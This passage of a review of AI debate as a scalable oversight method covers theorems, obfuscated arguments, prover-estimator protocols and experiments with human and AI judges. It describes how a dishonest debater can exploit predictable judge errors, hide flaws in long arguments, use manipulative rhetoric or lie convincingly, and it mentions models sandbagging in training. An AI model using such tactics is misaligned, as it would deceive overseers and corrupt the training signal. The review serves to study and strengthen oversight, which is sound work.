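$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \dots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, she can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge rules for her. With perfect play, debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check one model's answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

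The judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If the calculation has $s$ steps, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the debate, which is about 23 bits for a million steps.

### When a debater can predict the judge's errors

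Now suppose each of the 128 records has a 1% chance of being one the judge would misread, independently of the others. If the debaters can't predict which records those are, the one they end up disputing is no more likely to be misread than any other, so the final judgment is right 99% of the time. The seven rounds of splitting add no further errors, because the judge makes only one decision.

If a dishonest debater knows which records the judge would misread, however, a single one is enough. The chance that at least one of the 128 is of this kind is

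$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 0.72$$

The dishonest debater can steer the dispute to that record in either role. If Bob is dishonest and Alice's count is correct, he disputes the half containing the record each round, until the judge reads it and wrongly rules against her. If Alice is dishonest, she can state a total that is off by one, in the direction that matches the judge's mistake, and put the false number in the half containing the record. An honest Bob has to dispute the half with the false number, so he also ends up at that record. The honest side can then count on winning only about 28% of the time.

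The judge is the same in both cases, and a test on randomly chosen records would still show 99% accuracy. A dishonest debater that could recognise just a tenth of the judge's errors in advance would find a usable one in about 12% of debates. To keep the risk from a fully informed debater below 1%, the judge would have to misread no more than about one record in 12,700. A debater may well learn to predict some errors during training, since playing thousands of games before similar judges rewards it for learning what they miss, as Wen's models did.

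Bigger lies are harder to defend in this game. If Alice claimed 41 reactions instead of 31, she would have to misstate at least ten records, and Bob would need the judge to read only one of them correctly. But a dishonest Bob can still defeat a perfectly accurate Alice if the judge misreads one record.

Irving and colleagues recognize that judges could be a weak point, particularly because of belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments for what one already believes. They suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training judges. But judges, like raters, can share mistakes, for instance if ambiguous shorthand in a record misleads all of them.

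### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

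A debater can build an obfuscated argument by repeatedly choosing supporting claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, at least one of ten such claims is almost certainly false, but even the debater who chose them may not know which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters know she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without revealing them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, which may be practically impossible. If he guesses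 a range, Alice will probably be right about it.

The judge could refuse to accept any long argument that depends on every step being right, but this would exclude many honest arguments. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any of many steps could have undermined them. Checking a few steps rarely distinguishes an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also right. If one step in a thousand is wrong, checking ten at random will find it only 1% of the time.

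Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they couldn't write a reasonably short argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. A pharmacist may recognise a dangerous combination of drugs because she has seen many similar ones. A customer who accepts her testimony benefits from that experience, whereas in a debate she would have to replace it with steps the judge can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar gap for AI models, whose own reasoning may be short even when the version people could judge is too long to produce.

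### Newer protocols

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. An honest Bob can check every step and point to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge checks a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. But this works only if the full argument is short enough to write down, so it doesn't help with knowledge that an expert or a model can't spell out.

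A second version allows for judges who don't all give the same answer. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because its method is flawed. She has to state the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The theorem requires that if the probability of each judgment changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most $K\delta$. The number of judgments needed grows with $K^2$.

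Alice's task here is to predict what the raters will think, so if three-quarters of them share a mistaken idea of what makes a study flawed, an answer of 75% still wins.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not require the full argument. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part and divides it further, and they repeat this until the judge rules on one small claim. Along the way, Alice gains when she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimates are too high or too low, and the gain depends on how far off they are.

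Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she again hides a flaw among ten parts in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Bob can therefore keep Alice from gaining much without finding the flaw.

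The difficulty is that Bob could also defeat a good argument by expressing a little doubt about every part of it. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, an argument is $\rho$-stable when

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

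For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice concludes that most studies do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to threaten this conclusion, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on 128 steps all being right, $\rho$ is 128, and a 1% doubt about each step can undermine it.

The main theorem has two parts. If an honest Alice knows the right answer to every part of a stable argument with $d$ levels, she can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. If she gives wrong answers, Bob can keep her average reward close to zero without using much more computing power than she does. The second part doesn't require stability, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects some true claims but still doesn't reward false ones. With $\rho = 4$ and seven levels, however, the guaranteed reward is only 1/65,536,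 which could be hard to detect in training. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) show that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But the judge then needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent, and Levy's doubts about whether novices can assess experts' independence apply here too. In the discussion below their article, Barnes writes that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. Irving adds that the debaters must have similar abilities, because a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob can't defend against.

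Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. They offer protocols that use one model and work if the conclusion would still hold with a small fraction of the human judgments wrong. A false conclusion must then rest on many false answers, so random checks can find one. If 5% of the answers are false, 59 random checks will include a false one about 95% of the time, no matter how long the argument is. The model also has to prove that the conclusion follows from the answers. If a single wrong answer could change the conclusion, the judge might have to check them all.

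### What the theorems assume about the judge

| Protocol | Assumption about the models | Assumption about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited computing power and perfect play | Applies a fixed rule without error |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The honest side can write out or check the full argument | Human answers, or their probabilities, set the standard of correctness |
| Prover-estimator debate | Similar abilities, and a stable argument when the prover is honest | Human judgment counts as the truth on the final claim |
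| Single-model protocols for robust conclusions | One model, which may be dishonest | Any wrong answers are too few to change the conclusion |

None of the three debate theorems covers a judge who is badly wrong about certain questions in ways debaters can predict. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left this as an open problem in 2023.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, set out how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe to use for research inside an AI company. One of their key assumptions is "good human input," meaning that people's judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up in debates. They treat this as one of the main gaps in the argument. They limit the model's work to questions on which they expect people to be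 less biased, and exclude those that involve value judgments. The argument also requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and evidence that the models aren't deliberately avoiding good strategies during training. They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet.

UK AISI also calls systematic human error "a major problem" in a list of research questions for its Alignment Project. It asks for a form of prover-estimator debate in which Bob could stop Alice from asking the judge questions that exploit human bias. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, gives an example of why Bob might need to. Suppose people always find cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. Alice writes the claims, so she can word them to exploit this. If Bob gives accurate probabilities, he will disagree with the judge. If he predicts the judge's answers instead,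 those answers may be inconsistent with one another, which Alice can also exploit.

Irving replies that debate is a quick way of getting the result that people would reach if they judged every small question. If their bias would make that result wrong, debate would give a wrong result even if it worked perfectly. He thinks better protocols might still cope with some kinds of bias. For example, a protocol could let Bob overrule the judge on a limited share of questions, say 1%, so that Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any 1% of them. It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1% should be taken from. A judge might be right about 99% of the records that hospitals ordinarily produce, but the debaters could keep bringing up strange ones, most of which belong to the remaining 1%.

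Some small questions may have no answer that a judge can look up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that when people break a difficult research question into parts, some parts are likely to remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. They discuss using AI to research AI safety, where one such part might be how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. A debate about the two drugs could similarly come down to how far the results of a trial in healthy young volunteers apply to elderly patients. The judge would then face the novice/two-expert problem again, on a narrower question.

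Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they consider it an open question how often this is true. They also think existing protocols have no good way to combine parts that depend on the same doubtful assumption.

### What the judge is justified in believing

Suppose the debate over the 128 patients ends with the judge reading one record and ruling for Alice. The judge has direct justification for believing that Alice was right about this patient, since anyone who can read the record can see what it reports. But the judge hasn't read the other 127 records. To conclude that 31 patients had a harmful reaction, the judge has to trust that Bob would have found and shown any mistake in Alice's total.

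The strength of the evidence depends on how often Bob defeats Alice's false claims. Suppose Alice wins 99% of the time when her claim is true. If Bob defeats 95% of her false claims, her victory multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.99/0.05, or about 20. A judge who began with even odds should be about 95% confident. If Bob defeats only 10% of her false claims, perhaps because she uses obfuscated arguments, her victory multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and the judge should be about 52% confident. The judge may have read the same record and feel equally sure about that patient in both cases.

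The judge can't tell from the record which of these cases applies. A judge who took Alice's victory as proof that Bob would have caught any mistake would be reasoning like Roxanne, who trusted her fuel gauge after checking it only against its own readings. A reliabilist could still say that the judge is justified in believing the total if debates like this one usually end with the right answer. A local reductionist would want the judge to have some reason to think that they do.

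A user who later asks the trained model about the drugs may not see a debate. In that case, the user lacks even the judge's direct justification for the small question and has to rely on the developer's evidence that training by debate has made the model's answers reliable.

The theorems can give the developer part of that evidence, because they identify conditions under which honest answers win. The developer still has to find out whether real models and judges meet those conditions on the questions that matter. Buhl and colleagues report that, in experiments so far, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage.

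## Experiments with non-expert human judges

To test whether debate helps a judge, researchers have to know the right answer while the judge does not. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021, called sandwiching because the AI model stands between non-experts and experts. The non-experts judge the model's answers with the help of debate or some other method, and researchers mark their judgments against the experts' answers. In the drug example, people without medical training would judge debates about drug interactions, and pharmacists who took no part in the debates would provide the answer key. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as reliable performance by the non-expert, together with justified confidence that the work is correct.

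The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains the hope behind the design, which is that raising non-experts to the level of experts is evidence that a method could also raise experts above their own level. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that a superhuman model would mislead a pharmacist in much the same ways as today's models mislead a layperson. Sandwiching also can't reveal the experts' own mistakes, because the researchers treat the experts' answers as correct.

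### Stories the judge could not read

Expert answers are expensive, so most early experiments instead used questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long and counted anyone who had read the story as an expert. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for a right and a wrong answer to each question, and 194 online workers then had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose. The workers did best when they saw short extracts the writers had picked, and adding the writers' arguments did not improve their results further. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without arguments as with them.

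Debate did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which hid the story from the judge completely. The debaters, mainly student debaters, could quote short passages that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancy sessions, in which a single person argued for an answer that was right half the time. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancy sessions, too close to tell apart.

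In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between AIs, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. In a separate test with AI judges, Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments. This made the judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, presumably because in a debate the honest side became more persuasive too.

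But Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story. The judges had no access to the text, but they could understand any sentence they were shown from it. A lay judge who reads a verified sentence from a drug trial may still not know what it implies.

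Researchers at New York University tried to test debate with judges who also lacked understanding. They asked people who couldn't program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while AI models argued for each answer. The judges could search the web, but on average they visited less than one site per session. The researchers abandoned the project after two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. On easy questions the models argued too weakly for wrong answers, and on hard ones the models on both sides made too many mistakes. Judges also did so well with a single consultant that debate could add little. The researchers didn't count this as evidence against debate, because the models weren't skilled enough at deception to test whether debate protects against it.

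### Judges who already had an opinion

People often have prior opinions about medicine, unlike the plot of a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two copies of GPT-4o debating, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single GPT-4o consultant.

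Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from the people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% after consultancy. The sceptics improved under both methods, with a difference between the two small enough to be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also recorded which side each consultant took, so we can calculate from their figures how much its arguments changed judges' opinions. When the consultant argued for the right answer, the share of judges who agreed with it rose from 62% to 84%. When it argued for the wrong answer, the share rose from 39% to 63%. Its arguments therefore raised agreement by 22 percentage points when it was right and 23.5 when it was wrong. In Goldman's terms, the change in judges' opinions hardly discriminated between truth and falsehood.

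A judge can also have an opinion about the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, along with answers from GPT-4 that they described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also had a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers.

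On average, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant moved towards a wrong answer after finding nothing that "specifically disputed" it. Failing to find a defeater is good evidence only for someone who would probably have found one if it existed, but this participant was a layperson who had read about an unfamiliar subject for 20 minutes.

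Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an early sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people who chatted with a model did better than both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't exchange any messages with the model. This suggests that many of them gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can easily outperform either party alone, but it provides no check on the model when the person doesn't know the answer.

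### Debates about unfamiliar science

The largest of these experiments on judges' beliefs appeared in October 2026. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. These included nuclear fusion, 3D printing of organs and mirror molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in living things. They recruited about 690 people for five experiments and analysed the answers of 507. Each person said what they believed about the general topic, chose one statement from a pair, saw a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had no hidden text to quote from, so their only advantage was that they knew more than the judges.

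Among the 92 people who answered a question, judged a debate about it, and then answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 who talked to a single consultant instead, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debate.

The debate group started unusually low, since people in all the experiments averaged about 48% beforehand, so part of its rise may be a return towards the average. Its final accuracy, 53 right answers out of 92, is also not clearly better than guessing, nor clearly better than the consultancy group's. The stronger evidence for debate comes from which people changed their minds. Carro and colleagues' percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

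| Protocol | Began right and switched | Began wrong and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

A consultant led people to abandon right answers about as often as wrong ones, as GPT-4o did in Rahman's experiment. Debate corrected nearly five people for each one it misled. If people had been guessing again, those whose first answer was right would have switched about as often as those whose first answer was wrong.

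Judges' prior beliefs still mattered a great deal. Among those who began with the right general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist, accuracy on the specific question rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Among the 45 who began with the wrong one, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The second improvement is large but not statistically significant in a group of that size, and judges with the wrong general belief stayed below 50% under every protocol Carro and colleagues tried.

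Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a related question instead of the one the models had debated. They were right 58.4% of the time. Because this is close to the 57.6% accuracy on debated questions, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. But 58.4% did not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests), and the data are compatible with judges doing up to 13 points worse or 15 points better on related questions than on debated ones. The experiment therefore does not show whether any benefit transferred. Transfer matters for training because the developer needs judges' verdicts to improve a model's answers to questions that nobody has debated.

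Combining judges' answers improved accuracy. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had seen the same debate but hadn't discussed it before answering. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. This is only slight evidence for weighting by confidence, because the advantage over simple voting is a difference of two groups out of 72. In groups that talked after the debate, discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from about 66 to 71.

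Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from sources such as NASA's publications, and no experts in the ten topics checked them. The experiment therefore lacks the expert evaluation used in sandwiching, though many of the facts are easy to look up.

When AI models judged the same debates, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after debate if the belief was true and slightly less accurate if it was false, whereas people with false beliefs had moved towards the truth. Panels of three or seven AI judges did not become significantly more accurate after debate.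 Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew many of the facts already.

### When one side uses manipulative rhetoric

Carro's debaters had no special training in winning over judges. Liu and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, tested debates in which one side had a rhetorical advantage. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. They then rewrote one side's later speeches using one of four rhetorical techniques that exploit known biases in human judgment. They did this for the honest side in some debates and for its opponent in others, which let them separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

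Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. Averaged over all four techniques, the shift towards the side using the rhetoric was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The experiment supports a general effect but doesn't show which techniques produce it.

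Liu and colleagues tried each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if it moved at least one of them in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates selected for their influence, and the effect of ordinary rhetoric could be smaller. But training a debater to win involves similar selection, over many more attempts. Both debaters could learn the same techniques in training, though, and their effects might partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used these techniques.

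Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side was using the rhetoric. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them from it, but judges answered this question after giving their verdicts, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it biased.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The honest side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may come from how hard the stories were rather than from speaking order.

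### Reasons or persuasion

A judge who reaches the right verdict may have responded to evidence, or may have found one side more convincing for other reasons that happened to coincide with the truth. Some results suggest that judges do respond to evidence. In Parrish's first experiment, the extracts helped people but the arguments didn't. When Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong, they attributed 8% of the errors to rhetoric and style. In 38% of the errors, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 46% the honest side had failed to make good use of its evidence. (An error could have several causes.) In Liu's experiment, participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who gave other explanations. That is only a correlation, and some stories may have had better physical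 evidence than others.

Judges may also notice that a debater is lying badly. In Michael's experiment, they were right in 87% of consultancies when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but in only 74% when it argued for the right one, because they could tell from its clumsy lies which side it was on. By comparison, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. In Goldman's scheme, clumsy lying is evidence from a speaker's performance, and judges lose that evidence once models learn to lie well.

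The consultancy results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models have learned to argue about as well for false claims as for true ones. If GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5 had argued noticeably worse for false claims, judges should have resisted those claims more than true ones, and consultancy would have raised accuracy, but it didn't. Debate did raise accuracy with the same models, which is a point in its favour, because judges seem to have gained something from comparing two cases that they wouldn't have gained from either case alone.

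The judges may often have gained a fact they could check against their own memory. In one of Carro's debates about supersonic aircraft, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while its opponent maintained that nobody had developed an aircraft that could reliably fly at such speeds for commercial use. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle that without knowing anything else about aviation policy. That judge has a reason for the verdict, and the debate has narrowed the dispute to a point the judge can decide, as Irving and colleagues hoped. Few people could check a claim about how fast the body clears a drug from memory in the same way.

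### The verdicts as training labels

Suppose a developer trains a model on verdicts like these. If a judge is equally accurate whichever answer is right, each verdict multiplies the odds on the chosen answer by the judge's chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The last column gives the number of judges the developer would need per question for the majority to be right at least 90% of the time, if the judges' mistakes were independent.

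| Experiment | Accuracy after debate | Odds multiplied by | Judges needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | 88% | 7.3 | 3 |
| Michael and colleagues, hidden story, human debaters | 84% | 5.3 | 3 |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 70.1% | 2.3 | 9 |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 57.6% | 1.4 | about 70 |

A reliabilist could say that a single verdict in Khan's experiment justifies belief in the answer. A single verdict in Carro's experiment does not, because a process has to be right well over half the time to justify belief. But the high accuracy figures come from questions that a quotation can settle, so they don't justify much confidence in verdicts about drugs.

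The independence that the last column assumes is also doubtful, because people share misconceptions. About half the judges in Carro's debate condition began with the wrong general belief. If four-fifths of a developer's raters did, the accuracy rates Carro and colleagues found for the two groups would give

$$0.8 \times 0.444 + 0.2 \times 0.702 \approx 0.496$$

and if nine-tenths did, about 0.47. Those rates are rough, since each comes from fewer than 50 people. But if they held, adding judges would make the majority less accurate.

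The developer could instead keep only the verdicts that judges felt sure about. In one set of debates in Khan's experiment, dropping verdicts with confidence below 75% left about two-thirds of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of them. Carro and colleagues found 75% accuracy among the 28% of verdicts with confidence of at least 85. Rahman's judges were overconfident, particularly when they felt most sure. A developer therefore needs questions with known answers to find out how far to trust confident verdicts on a given subject. The remaining verdicts may also come mostly from easier questions, where the model needed the least correction.

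Verdicts from people who defer to the model may be highly accurate if the model is, but they can't correct its errors in training because they agree with it whether or not it is right. A hospital might reasonably prefer a deferential judge who is right 75% of the time to a critical one who is right 70% of the time, but a developer could learn more from the critical one. Consultancy is a weak test for this problem because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to it does no better than chance. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method helped human judges more than simply showing them a leading model's own answer.

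These experiments also gave the judge one right answer and one wrong one. In training, both of a model's answers may be wrong. How to choose between them in a way that improves the model is an underexplored problem, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The talk also distinguishes helping a supervisor judge more accurately from training a model to answer more accurately. The experiments with human judges measured only the supervisor's accuracy, and none trained a model on the verdicts.

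## Experiments with weaker AI judges

To train a model by debate, a developer needs a verdict on every debate, and one training run can involve many thousands of debates. People are too slow and expensive to judge that many, so researchers mostly use an AI judge. They choose one weaker than the debaters, hoping that the gap in ability will roughly match the gap between a person and a more capable AI.

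### What a weaker model can stand in for

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind article by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, gives another reason for using AI judges. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters.) A single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which is too much for anyone to check quickly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. If that happens, experiments with AI judges directly test how oversight will work in practice.

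Experiments with AI judges are weaker evidence about human judges than experiments with people. An AI judge has usually learned from much the same text as the debaters, so it is likely to share their errors. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but had mixed effects on AI judges, so results for one don't carry over reliably to the other.

Early results with AI judges were modest. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but a better comparison is with a judge who gets no help. Compared with judging alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see. On text questions without a hidden article, debate helped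 GPT-3.5 but made the weakest judge do worse, along with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

In other experiments, the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. On text questions without a hidden article, the consultant was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right just as often without correcting any mistakes. When another model argued against the chosen answer, the judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

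### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an opponent makes a difference. A model called the proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic decides whether the solution is right and explains why, and a weaker judge then rules on it. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a view it rejects, and the judge can see both the problem and the solution. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its own solution and there is no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in grids, all with answers that a computer can check.

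Since the proposers were often right, a judge who approved everything could look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For each of these two classes, they calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and then averaged the two results. Here $TP$ is the number of solutions that the judge correctly put in the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly put there, and $FN$ the number it wrongly left out. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge who approves them all is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

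The table gives the results for five pairs of models. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem rather than just summarised what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
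| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, mainly because consultancy then worked better. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

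Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. Checking solutions must be easier for the models than solving the problems, and the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. All five debaters met the first condition, but in the last two pairs the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so it had nothing useful to add.

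The judge must also verify the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. For example, if the critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge should trace what the program does with an empty list. In the pairs that improved, the judges nearly always did this kind of checking. The gpt-oss judge did it much less often with a critic than without one.

Unlike adding a critic, adding a second independent consultant in the first pair brought no significant improvement, though it used more computing power. Longer debates didn't help either. Judges that saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges that also read the rebuttals, and the two groups reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time in the pairs that improved.

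### Checking or deferring

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are enough to suggest a hypothesis but not to establish a law. The small number matters especially here because both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge, so even a judge who made perfect use of its verdicts would have gained nothing. The two failures therefore don't show that the judge has to check what the critic says. Testing this would require a pair in which the critic is clearly better than the judge but the judge merely summarises what the critic says.

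On a simple inheritance view, such a judge should still improve. If the critic classifies 85% of solutions correctly and the judge alone gets 70% right, the judge can reach 85% by adopting the critic's verdicts. In the three pairs that improved, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if they had adopted its verdicts.

Later evidence makes this explanation more likely. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update from June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairs on mathematics, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight pairs. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which would account for some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge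 is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view, although they had told it to verify the solution for itself. The critic's conclusion can influence a judge even when the judge works through the problem at length.

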